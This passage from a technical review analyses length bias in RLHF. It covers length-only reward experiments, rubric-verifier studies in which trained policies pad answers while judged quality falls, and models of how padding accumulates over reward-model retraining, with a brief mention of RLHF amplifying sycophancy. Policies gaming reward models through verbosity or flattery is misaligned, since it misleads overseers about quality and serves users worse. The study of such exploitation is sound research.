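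The length-only reward matched the learned reward models. Its win rate was 56 per cent on WebGPT, compared with 58 for standard PPO, and 64 per cent on RLCD, compared with 63. A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two points, so the differences are too small to distinguish the two kinds of reward on any of the datasets.

On Stack, more than half of the policy's reward gain remained when responses of equal length were compared, which suggests that the policy had learned something besides length. Yet a policy rewarded only for length did just as well with the judges. A gain in non-length reward therefore doesn't guarantee better answers either, since the reward model can be wrong about other features too.

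Singhal and colleagues took the experiment to support the view that the improvements from RLHF are largely due to length. The same table is evidence that length does not account for all of the improvement.

On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens, 18 more than the SFT model. The longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens but won 48 per cent of comparisons, eight points fewer than the length-only policy. On RLCD the gap was twelve points, again in favour of the shorter answers. The judges were therefore not simply choosing by length. Training without the KL penalty supports this, because it produced much longer answers and lower win rates on both datasets. The methods performed alike only on Stack, where all of them produced answers near the token limit.

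So PPO changed something besides the length of the answers, even though the reward measured only length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. A policy can reach a target length by repeating itself, but repetitive text is improbable under the SFT model and so gets a large penalty. Fuller descriptions add length with a smaller penalty. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not examine the answers to confirm it.

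The baseline may also have been weak. The longest of eight random samples is sometimes long because it goes off topic, whereas a policy can learn to write slightly fuller answers to every prompt. PPO may also have made the policy's sampling less erratic, which would help under almost any reward. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may be biased towards long answers. Such a bias would have raised every trained policy's win rate against the SFT model, and standard PPO's most of all, since its WebGPT answers were nearly twice as long as those from the length-only run. Standard PPO's win rate on WebGPT was two points higher than the length-only run's. The comparison is indirect, because each policy was compared with the SFT model and not with the other policy, but it provides no evidence that the additional 112 tokens improved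 the answers.

The experiment establishes that a win over the SFT model is weak evidence of what a reward model has learned, because a formula that ignores the content of the answer can produce the same win.

### Changes to the optimisation

If PPO exploits the reward model's preference for length, restricting PPO might lead it to increase reward in other ways. Singhal and colleagues tried four restrictions.

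The first was the stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04. In the earlier example of a policy that gives only the SFT model's longest answers, this raises the penalty from 0.09 to about 0.28 points, which is still well below the WebGPT policy's gain. Even larger coefficients hindered learning altogether.

They also subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

R′ = R + (1 − len(y)/N) · σ

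N is a reference length, set close to the SFT model's average, and σ is a running average of the standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT, where N was 100, a 200-token answer lost one standard deviation of reward and a 50-token answer gained half of one.

In another variant, they discarded every answer more than 24 tokens above that reference length and replaced it with a random answer from the same batch, so PPO never reinforced a long answer. Finally, they rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, a technique that other researchers had used to stabilise training and that does not use length.

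The win rates below are against standard PPO. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Omitting long answers | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
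| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| SFT model, no PPO | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |

Every policy that learned at all still wrote longer answers than the SFT model and got less reward than standard PPO. Six of the eight also lost to standard PPO by a statistically significant margin.

Both exceptions are on WebGPT, where reward scaling and omitting long answers cut the average answer by about 100 tokens but barely changed the judges' verdicts. This fits the suspicion that most of the text beyond 156 tokens was run-on. If the judges favour length, the shorter answers may even have been better.

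The RLCD results are less encouraging. The stronger KL penalty left answers slightly longer than standard PPO's and still reduced the win rate to 43 per cent. Because the KL penalty limits length only weakly, it probably restrained mainly other changes in the policy.

The four failures occurred in the two methods that act on length directly. Singhal and colleagues read them as evidence that PPO depends on length to make progress. That seems plausible for WebGPT, where the reward follows length so closely that a length penalty may cancel most of the signal. But stricter versions of a constraint generally hampered learning more, so a gentler penalty might have avoided some of the failures.

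PPO made less progress under the restrictions, but for the policies that did learn, the share of the gain that came with length stayed about the same. This is the main reason Singhal and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward model rather than the optimiser, and the success of the balanced reward model on Stack supports their view.

Responses also grow longer under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or PPO. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The growth was smaller than with PPO, but it shows that the effect is not specific to PPO.

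### Rewards from written criteria

All of these runs used one small model from 2023 and reward models that learned from preference pairs. Since then, developers have begun to use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A criterion might require that an answer to a medical question list at least three symptoms. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The verifier doesn't rate the answer as a whole, so length might matter less.

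Answers still grew a great deal in two studies from 2026. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. During training, the average answer to the medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

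Their checkpoints also show that nearly half of the growth in answer length on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, came in the first fifth of the run. Answers grew from 2,067 to 2,692 characters in the first 75 steps and reached 3,444 by the end, after more than 425 steps. HealthBench scores levelled off after about 375 steps, while answers kept getting slightly longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues asked three leading language models to compare the trained policy with the original model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 overall.

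This comes closer to demonstrating length exploitation than anything in the WebGPT experiment, because reward and length rose while an independent assessment of quality fell. The assessment was not entirely neutral, though, because the judges without a rubric were told to count conciseness among the qualities they scored and to score a long list with several errors lower than a short accurate answer. Judges with different instructions might have been more lenient. On HealthBench prompts, the overall loss was only 0.24 points.

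In the study mentioned in the previous section, the rubrics probably favoured longer answers because most of their weight was on criteria that require something to be present. After training, the policy met 42.5 per cent of these presence criteria, up from 27.6 per cent, but slightly fewer of the criteria about errors and unwanted content. Within each prompt, the correlation between answer length and the share of presence criteria met was 0.53. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was hardly higher, because these answers made more claims of every kind.

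Mahmoud and colleagues call these patterns correlational and say that they "do not establish causation". Length, the number of claims and rubric satisfaction all rose during training, and any of them could have driven the others. Finding out which did would require changing the balance of the criteria and training again, which Mahmoud and colleagues name as a next step.

One part of the study comes close to an experiment, because it compares policies trained with two different verifiers and otherwise identical settings. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76 to 83 per cent of criteria, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 92 per cent. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weaker verifier and 2.8 times as long with the stronger one. Science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long, respectively. The direction of the difference makes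 sense, because a verifier that gives credit for partial or implied matches offers more reward for loosely relevant text. However, each combination was run only once, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the gap.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics written by experts. They used seven verifiers on the legal questions and eight on the financial ones, and answers got longer with every verifier. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens for law and 2,400 for finance to about 4,900 by the last evaluation.

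That last figure depends heavily on the set-up. Answers were limited to 5,000 tokens, and by the end of training between 35 and 96 per cent of them reached the limit. Without it, answers would presumably have grown longer, and it hides any differences between verifiers like those Mahmoud and colleagues observed. The set-up also lacked an effective KL penalty to restrain the policies. But Mahmoud and colleagues used one, with a coefficient of 0.01, and their answers still nearly tripled in length, so the lack of a penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

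Scores rose along with length. Three reference models not used in the training scored the original model 0.23 on the financial questions and the trained policies between 0.34 and 0.46. But those models applied the same kind of rubric, so their scores are a weaker check than a judgement made without one. A legal question may well need an answer of more than 1,900 tokens, and Plesner and colleagues state that their observations cannot distinguish useful elaboration from an incentive to be verbose. They ran no dedicated test for reward exploitation.

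Training with a rubric can also make answers shorter. Plesner and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on HealthBench with a verifier whose verdicts matched the reference models' only about half the time. The model's average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The verifier's verdicts were nearly random, so it apparently did not reliably reward additional content.

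### Longer reasoning in mathematics

Policies trained on mathematics problems may also write longer responses, because they work through more steps before answering. This is a different phenomenon, so figures for it do not belong with the ones above. In mathematics, as Plesner and colleagues note, a program can check the final answer against a known solution. When the reward depends only on that check, extra text raises the reward only if it makes a correct final answer more likely.

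A preference-trained reward model or a rubric verifier scores the text that the user will read, so extra words there can earn reward directly. Growth in the reasoning that precedes a checked answer is not, on its own, evidence of length exploitation, although reasoning in mathematics can still be wasteful. Developers also sometimes add a length term to the reward, which would reintroduce a direct incentive for longer or shorter reasoning.

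## Why length can add up over rounds, or stop growing

In every run described so far, the reward source stayed fixed. Retraining the reward model on new labels changes which answers earn reward. The effect on padding depends mainly on whether the reward model or the raters are at fault, and on how far each round lets the policy move from where it started.

### A formula for repeated rounds

The case for retraining can be put as a formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised policies against small reward models and tracked the gold reward from the larger model that had supplied the labels. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

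R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the policy's KL distance from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in most of these runs. The gold reward rises, peaks and then falls as the policy moves further from that point.

Suppose that developers cover the same distance in k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

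R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward in a single run peaks at 1.36 at about 7 nats and falls to 0.76 by 32 nats. Four rounds covering the same 32 nats reach 4.68. This gain occurs because the policy starts each round close to data its reward model was trained on.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model is as easy to exploit as the first. Later models may be harder to exploit if developers keep their old labels, since Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more data had this effect. They may be easier to exploit if raters find later answers harder to compare.

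The formula also assumes that the distances d add up from round to round, which is true only if every round pushes the policy in the same direction. Four rounds of 2 nats each would then move the policy 32 nats from the start, because KL distance grows with the square of d. If the rounds pushed in unrelated directions, it would end up only about 8 nats away. A lasting preference for length could push the policy in the same direction every round.

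Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because the underlying law breaks down at very short distances. If the formula held for any number of rounds, the best achievable gold reward would grow in proportion to that number without limit, which can't be right.

### What retraining can and cannot correct

The gold reward stands in for the raters, so if they prefer padding, the formula would count padding as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. As an example of such a mismatch, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

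They also use length to illustrate two ways a reward model can go wrong. The reward model may overgeneralise from training data in which longer answers were better. New labels on the policy's longer answers should correct this error. Alternatively, length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long, and the policy then adds length without adding information. By their account, this second kind of loss mostly affects α, which retraining doesn't change in the formula because α is assumed to be constant. But if raters compared padded answers with informative ones of the same length and noticed the padding, their labels would provide the evidence that the reward model lacked.

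The reward model's slope, meaning the extra score it gives per extra token, can be split into three parts:

learned slope = value of the extra content + rater bias + reward-model error

New labels shrink only the last part. Repeated rounds therefore roughly separate the two faults, because a preference for length that survives several rounds of plentiful new labels probably comes from the raters. Retraining cannot show whether the raters are right to prefer longer responses.

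*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies generative models that train repeatedly on their own outputs after people have selected the ones they like. It proves that this procedure maximises the expected reward if the selection follows a reward model. If people prefer padded responses, the repeated training will therefore produce padding.

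### A worked model of length

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a constant preference for length can affect answer length over several rounds. The SFT model's answers have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40. The reward model scores answers on length alone, at 0.01 points per token, so an answer has a 69 per cent chance of being preferred to one that is 80 tokens shorter. The KL coefficient, written c because β is taken, is 0.2.

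The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / c )

π_ref is the policy from which the penalty measures distance. The formula multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For normally distributed lengths and a constant slope, the result is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean:

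increase in mean length = slope × variance / c = 0.01 × 1,600 / 0.2 = 80 tokens

The average answer grows from 100 to 180 tokens, which puts the policy 2 nats from the SFT model. The policy gains 0.8 points of reward and loses 0.4 to a penalty.

The same relationship applies to traits other than length. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. They show that under weak optimisation, the average of any measured trait changes by approximately its covariance with the reward among the starting model's answers, divided by c. When the reward is proportional to length, the covariance between length and reward is the slope times the variance of length.

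The normal distribution keeps the arithmetic simple but makes very long answers rare. With a gamma distribution, which has a longer right tail, the same mean and standard deviation would give an optimum of 500 tokens after one round. If the next round built on that policy, there would be no finite optimum, and answers would grow until they reached the token limit. The figures below are therefore useful for comparing cases but not for predicting the length of real answers.

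### Where each round starts

Suppose raters keep the same preference in every round, so each new reward model learns the same slope of 0.01. Whether length keeps growing then depends on the reference policy. If the penalty always refers to the SFT model, every round has the same optimum and the average stays at 180 tokens. If it refers to the policy from the previous round, each round adds another 80 tokens, so the average over four rounds is 180, 260, 340 and then 420. No single round moves the policy more than 2 nats, but the last policy is 32 nats from the SFT model.

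*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same choice in general terms. A fixed reference keeps the policy near the SFT model. Updating the reference each round limits how far the policy moves in that round, but lets the changes add up. The paper treats this as a trade-off because a policy that can move further may do better on its training tasks but worse on others.

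*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, using a weighted mixture of the initial and current policies as the reference. With equal weights, the length model gives 180, 220, 240 and 250 tokens over successive rounds and levels off at 260. Length still accumulates, but even a modest pull towards the SFT model eventually stops the growth.

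In theory, updating the reference under a constant reward is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that k rounds with coefficient c have the same optimum as one run with coefficient c/k. A single run with a coefficient of 0.05 would take the length model to 420 tokens. This kind of growth comes from the total amount of optimisation, not from the new labels.

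The two procedures gave different results in practice when Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used one reward model throughout training and a larger one to judge the results. A policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78 per cent of the time when they periodically updated the KL reference, and 62 per cent with an ordinary fixed penalty. Weakening the fixed penalty did not close the gap. They attribute the advantage to training settling in regions where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward, and where the reward model tends to be more accurate. One of their four models showed no benefit. They report quality and not length, so the experiment doesn't test whether length accumulates, but it does show that policies with the same theoretical optimum can differ a good deal.

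Many real runs also stop long before they reach the optimum. At the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the length model's optimum would be 16,000 tokens longer than the SFT model's average answer. A penalty that weak hardly restrains length, so length depends mainly on how long the run lasts and which policy it starts from. Wolf and colleagues note that KL distance compounds when each policy continues from the previous one.

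The choice of reference model also affects whether retraining can undo earlier padding. Suppose that 0.006 of the original slope was reward-model error, and that new labels remove it after the first round. With the SFT model as the reference, average length falls from 180 to 132 tokens and stays there. With the previous policy as the reference, it keeps rising, to 212, 244 and 276. The new reward model is accurate but still gives a small positive reward for length, so nothing pushes the policy to remove the padding that the error caused.

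### When raters stop wanting more

A constant slope is unlikely to last, because raters eventually find extra length a nuisance. Suppose the raters' slope is 0.01 at 100 tokens, falls in a straight line to zero at 300 and is negative beyond that. Each new reward model learns the slope at the average length of the latest answers. If the penalty is measured from the previous policy, the average length after successive rounds is 180, 228, 257 and 274 tokens. Each round covers 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 300, where growth stops.

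These averages assume that the reward model applies the same slope to longer answers. A reward model that learned the entire curve from the start would reflect the shrinking benefit of length, and the averages would be 157, 189, 209 and 223 tokens. The end point would still be 300.

Stable length is not evidence that padding has gone. At 300 tokens, raters are indifferent to slightly longer or shorter answers, but 120 tokens may have served users better. Raters comparing two answers may take detail as a sign of effort, while users have to search through it for the sentence they need.

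If the penalty is measured against the SFT model instead, retraining can make length fall before it settles. The first round gives 180 tokens. Raters who see answers of that length prefer longer ones less strongly, so the next reward model has a slope of 0.006 and the next policy averages 148 tokens. The following rounds give 161 and 156, and length settles at 157. At that length, raters would still prefer longer answers, but the penalty cancels the reward for adding length.

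Wolf and colleagues relate this kind of end point to work on predictions that change what they predict. They call a reward model performatively stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining on that policy's answers gives back the same reward model. Known results guarantee steady convergence to such a point only if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO does not generally meet this condition.

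The length model can fail to converge for the same reason. With a KL coefficient of 0.08 instead of 0.2, the first policy averages 300 tokens. At that length, raters are indifferent to extra length, so the second reward model doesn't reward it and the second policy returns to 100 tokens. The third goes back to 300, and the cycle repeats. Real training is unlikely to alternate so regularly, especially if developers keep old labels, but a single round of shorter answers would not prove that the problem had been solved.

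Growth can also slow without any change in the raters, because the increase in each round is proportional to the variance of length. If the standard deviation of a policy's answer lengths were 20 tokens instead of 40, each round would add 20 tokens instead of 80. Shapira and colleagues likewise point out that optimisation can hardly amplify agreement with false beliefs in a model that almost never varies its answer.

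### How longer answers change the labels

The assumption that raters' preference for length weakens linearly is only a guess. There is little direct evidence on how the learned slope changes as the answers in the label pool get longer, and plausible mechanisms could make it steeper or flatter.

Several effects would weaken the preference for longer answers. An extra 50 tokens are harder to notice in a long answer than in a short one. The scores that Zhao and colleagues fitted against length flattened in a similar way, although they came from a reward model and not from raters. Padding also makes length a less reliable sign of information. In the first round, longer answers may win because they contain more information. Once the policy pads everything, that is no longer reliably true, and raters who read carefully will start to choose the shorter answer.

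However, the slope can weaken without reaching zero. If raters respond to the ratio of the two lengths rather than the difference in tokens, the slope halves each time the average length doubles. With the previous policy as the reference, the averages are then 180, 224, 260 and 291 tokens. The fourth-round average is close to the 274 tokens in the earlier case, where length was about to stop growing. After ten rounds, the average would be 429 tokens, compared with 299 in the earlier case. A few rounds of slowing growth are therefore weak evidence that length will stop growing.

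Other mechanisms would strengthen the slope. Long answers take more effort to check, and a rater who cannot tell which of two answers is more accurate may choose the one that looks more thorough. If successive policies also become more alike in quality, their answers may differ in little besides length. Reward models tend to rely on length when the comparisons contain little else to learn from, as the WebGPT results suggested.

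Comparisons between policies from different rounds, like those Meta collected for Llama 2, could have the same effect even with careful raters. If the new version is better and also wordier, raters will prefer its answers for their quality, but the reward model will learn that length predicts their choice.

Labels from earlier rounds can also keep the slope high. Suppose raters become indifferent to length at 300 tokens, and the reward model trains on equal numbers of labels from every round so far and learns a single average slope. The policy's averages are then 180, 244, 294 and 332 tokens. They pass 300 because the training data still includes labels on short answers, where raters preferred more length. This depends on the reward model being too simple to learn that the value of extra length changes as answers grow. A more flexible model could use the old labels to learn the whole curve,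 so discarding them is not obviously better.

Raters' preferences may also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), people's tastes shift towards the outputs they see, while the model trains on the outputs they select. When the model trains only on these selected outputs, a small initial advantage grows until one kind of output dominates. Mixing in enough reference data from another source leads to a single equilibrium, whatever the starting point. The analysis is not about length and has no separate reward model. If the result carried over, raters used to long answers might come to find short ones inadequate, and keeping some concise, independently written answers in the comparisons might limit the drift.

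### What each case predicts

The table gives the average length after each round in the main cases. "Previous" and "SFT" refer to the policy that the KL penalty measures distance from.

| Learned preference for length | Reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Previous | 180 | 260 | 340 | 420 | Keeps growing |
| Constant | SFT | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
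| Part was reward-model error, corrected after round 1 | Previous | 180 | 212 | 244 | 276 | Keeps growing |
| Part was reward-model error, corrected after round 1 | SFT | 180 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| Falls to zero at 300 tokens | Previous | 180 | 228 | 257 | 274 | 300 |
| Falls to zero at 300 tokens | SFT | 180 | 148 | 161 | 156 | 157 |
| Halves when length doubles | Previous | 180 | 224 | 260 | 291 | Keeps growing |

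When responses get longer each round, the cause is unclear unless the developers report which model each round started from. If each round continues training the previous round's policy, a constant preference for length is enough to produce steady growth, even if the labels are not getting worse. If every round restarts from the SFT model with the same penalty and the same amount of training, a constant preference produces no growth after the first round, so a continued rise would suggest that the reward models are learning a stronger preference for length.

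If response length falls after the first retraining, the new labels may have corrected an error in the reward model, or the raters may have tired of long answers. To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure the raters' preference for length directly in every round, by having them compare answers that differ in length but not in content.

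## What has been observed over repeated rounds

The most important quantity in the length model is how strongly raters prefer longer answers in each round, and its value had to be assumed. Observations of repeated training come mainly from simulations and from Meta's and Anthropic's publications about two early assistants. The simulations control the conditions well but measure overall quality rather than length. Meta's records include answer lengths, but the prompts and the training method also changed while the answers grew longer.

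### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran the most complete experiment. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from the AlpacaFarm project supplied the gold reward. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled one as preferred. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these labels for five epochs and used PPO to optimise the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds with each method, using eight random seeds for every combination except one, which had four because of the compute required.

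Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the gold model to see where the two scores diverged. The KL penalty hardly restrained the policies. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its reference lost only 0.02 points of reward. The experiment therefore tests how much retraining can reduce overoptimisation when little else limits it.

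Retraining the reward model reduced overoptimisation considerably, though some remained after the fourth round under every method. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model, and fell below zero. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the SFT model still had a positive gold reward at those distances, regardless of which labels their reward models had trained on. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came early, and for most methods the gains were small after the third round.

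Average scores understate how much the two sets of scores still disagreed. Wolf and colleagues also compared their full distributions, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. At large KL distances, the distributions diverged again in every round, fastest in the first. PPO reinforces the highest-scoring answers, so disagreement about those answers matters more than disagreement about typical ones.

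### Old labels, old reward models and old policies

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of choosing labels for the next reward model. Training on all the labels so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round this method had four times as many labels as in the first, so its advantage may come from having more data. The other two methods kept the amount of data constant, using either the newest labels alone or a sample from all rounds. They also avoided the first round's collapse. Since they used no extra data, the likely reason is that the later labels covered answers closer to the ones PPO was producing.

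When all the labels were kept, three quarters of those in the fourth round came from earlier policies, and the gold reward was still the highest of any method. This is some evidence against discarding old labels, even though labels on short answers in the length model kept the reward for length too high after answers had grown. However, overall quality could have improved even if length was judged less accurately.

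Combining old and new reward models made less difference. The researchers tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score for each answer, and averaging the models' weights. With the small reward models, none of these methods clearly improved on using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from keeping all the labels.

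The starting point of each round mattered most when something had already gone wrong. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while policies that restarted and used the same kind of labels improved every time. (This does not fit the paper's general statement that the last round was the best for every method.)

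Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's answers to a prompt had become too alike. PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes gives, so when those answers vary little, it has few better ones to reinforce. As a compromise, they also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final policies. These policies improved steadily but did not catch up with the ones that restarted, and the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover.

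The comparison was not quite even, because a policy that continued for four rounds had trained for 24,000 PPO steps, while one that restarted had trained for 6,000. Some of the damage may therefore be due to the amount of training. However, a developer who continues from the previous policy will usually have the same problem unless they shorten each round.

### What the simulation can say about length

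Neither the paper nor its appendices report how long the answers were. The paper mentions length bias only in its discussion of earlier research, as a common form of overoptimisation. The policies could generate at most 256 tokens per answer, which would have limited any growth in length. The study tests overoptimisation in general, so any conclusion about length has to be inferred.

If the first reward model wrongly rewarded padding, the padding probably shrank along with the rest of the gap, unless the gold model rewarded it too. The published results don't distinguish these cases. Measuring the average answer length in each round would help, and it would need no new training if the researchers kept the policies or their outputs.

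Wolf and colleagues observed that some policies failed to recover in overall quality, and this kind of persistence could plausibly affect length too. In the length model, each round changes the average answer length, up or down, in proportion to the variance of answer length. Suppose a policy has settled on uniformly long answers, with a standard deviation of 10 tokens instead of 40. A new reward model that penalised length as strongly as the original rewarded it would shorten the average answer by only 5 tokens, compared with 80 for the more varied policy. Correcting the reward model at that stage would undo little of the padding.

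### Other studies of retraining

Gains also diminished in a second simulation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and retrained the reward model as the policy changed. "Off-policy" data comes from a different version of the policy, so the method addresses the mismatch between a reward model's labels and the answers it has to score. The study is better evidence about retraining than about collecting fresh judgements.

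Ordinary PPO won 59.7 per cent of comparisons according to a gold model. The new method won 68.6, 71.7, 74.4 and 74.9 per cent after two, three, four and five iterations. The fifth iteration added only half a point, and all the figures come from a single random seed, so it is unclear whether that iteration helped. As with Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a rising gold-model score does not show how response length changed.

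The same study found that retraining too often can be harmful. Policies that had only 10,000 updates between reward models ended with lower gold scores than those with longer intervals, and they also did worse at the same KL distance. A possible reason is that the second network PPO uses to predict an answer's reward is inaccurate for a while after the reward model changes, which makes the policy's updates worse. The formula for repeated rounds doesn't account for this harm, since it predicts that splitting the same distance into more rounds always helps.

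A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that retrained the reward model on new labels and reported average answer length for each round. The closest studies report length but take their labels from a scoring model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) trained a policy over three iterations, using a reward model to score its new answers after each one. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the answers would win if both sides were equally long, rose by 13.7, 3.2 and 3.4 percentage points. Answers also became significantly longer. Because the win rate rose even after adjusting for length, the answers probably also improved somewhat in quality.

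*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less favourable results. Several iterative methods that rely on a learned preference model reached average lengths of 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third iteration, while their length-controlled win rates stalled. The paper attributes this to the evaluation judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which is biased towards longer answers. That bias can explain why long answers score well in the evaluation, but the policies were trained using the preference model, so it would explain their length only if the preference model had the same bias.

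Growth in response length is easier to show when the judge is fixed or the training data is synthetic. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that without a length penalty, answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third iteration. *AIPO* (2024) found that further iterations on synthetic data improved performance but made length exploitation worse.

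### Fourteen batches of labels at Meta

Llama 2 has the most detailed public record of length in a real training programme. Meta's developers collected about 1.4 million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches and used reward models trained on them to help train five successive versions of the chat model. They published the averages below for each batch, where a turn is one user message and its reply, and a sample is the whole dialogue up to and including the answer that the rater judged.

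| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per sample | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 4.0 | 555 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.9 | 603 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 653 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 4.1 | 655 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 662 | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 670 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 675 | 215 |
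| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 3.9 | 817 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 4.2 | 906 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

The average response grew by 63 per cent between the first batch and the last. It lengthened at first, but by the fifth batch it had fallen back almost to its original length. Most of the growth came between the fifth and eleventh batches, and the average rose by only 3 per cent over the last four.

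Meta says the samples became longer because its developers deliberately collected more dialogues with several turns. This can account for only part of the increase. The first batch had slightly more turns per dialogue than the last, yet its samples were little more than half as long. Sample length divided by the number of turns was 124 tokens in the first batch and 234 in the last. The explanation fits the later batches better. Between the eighth and the fourteenth, the number of turns rose by 19 per cent and the tokens per turn by 26 per cent, which together made the samples about 50 per cent longer. Even there, the number of turns does not directly explain why individual responses became longer.

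The increase in response length could have several causes other than padding. Meta asked its raters to start with fairly simple prompts and later move on to more complex ones and new skills. Reward model scores for the answers fell over successive batches, which Meta took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. A detailed plan takes more words than a single fact, so responses would have grown longer as the prompts changed even if the model had not become more verbose.

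The table also combines helpfulness and safety comparisons, which can differ greatly in length. In Anthropic's public preference data, Meta counted an average of 88 tokens per response in the helpfulness set and 46 in the harmlessness set. At those lengths, if the share of safety comparisons fell from a half to a fifth, the overall average would rise from 67 to 80 tokens, or 19 per cent, even if the model answered both kinds of prompt as before. These shares are invented, but they show that a change in the mixture could produce a substantial part of the growth.

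It is also unclear which model versions produced the responses in the table. Raters compared answers from two different model variants, sampled with varying randomness, and often one was the new version and the other its predecessor. The fourteen batches do not correspond to the five model versions in any obvious way. The average response length over such pairs can lag behind that of the newest version, and it doesn't show whether the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones. The table also has no reward or quality scores, which would be needed to show exploitation.

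### How length could carry over at Meta

Meta's training method could have made answers longer over successive versions. Up to and including the fourth version, the developers used only rejection sampling. The largest model generated several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and the developers fine-tuned the next version on the highest-scoring answers. Each new version started again from the base model, but padding could still carry over through the training examples. The third version, for example, trained only on answers sampled from the second. If the second version's answers were padded, the third learned from padded examples, and if the reward model preferred the longest of them, those examples were longer than the second version's typical answers.

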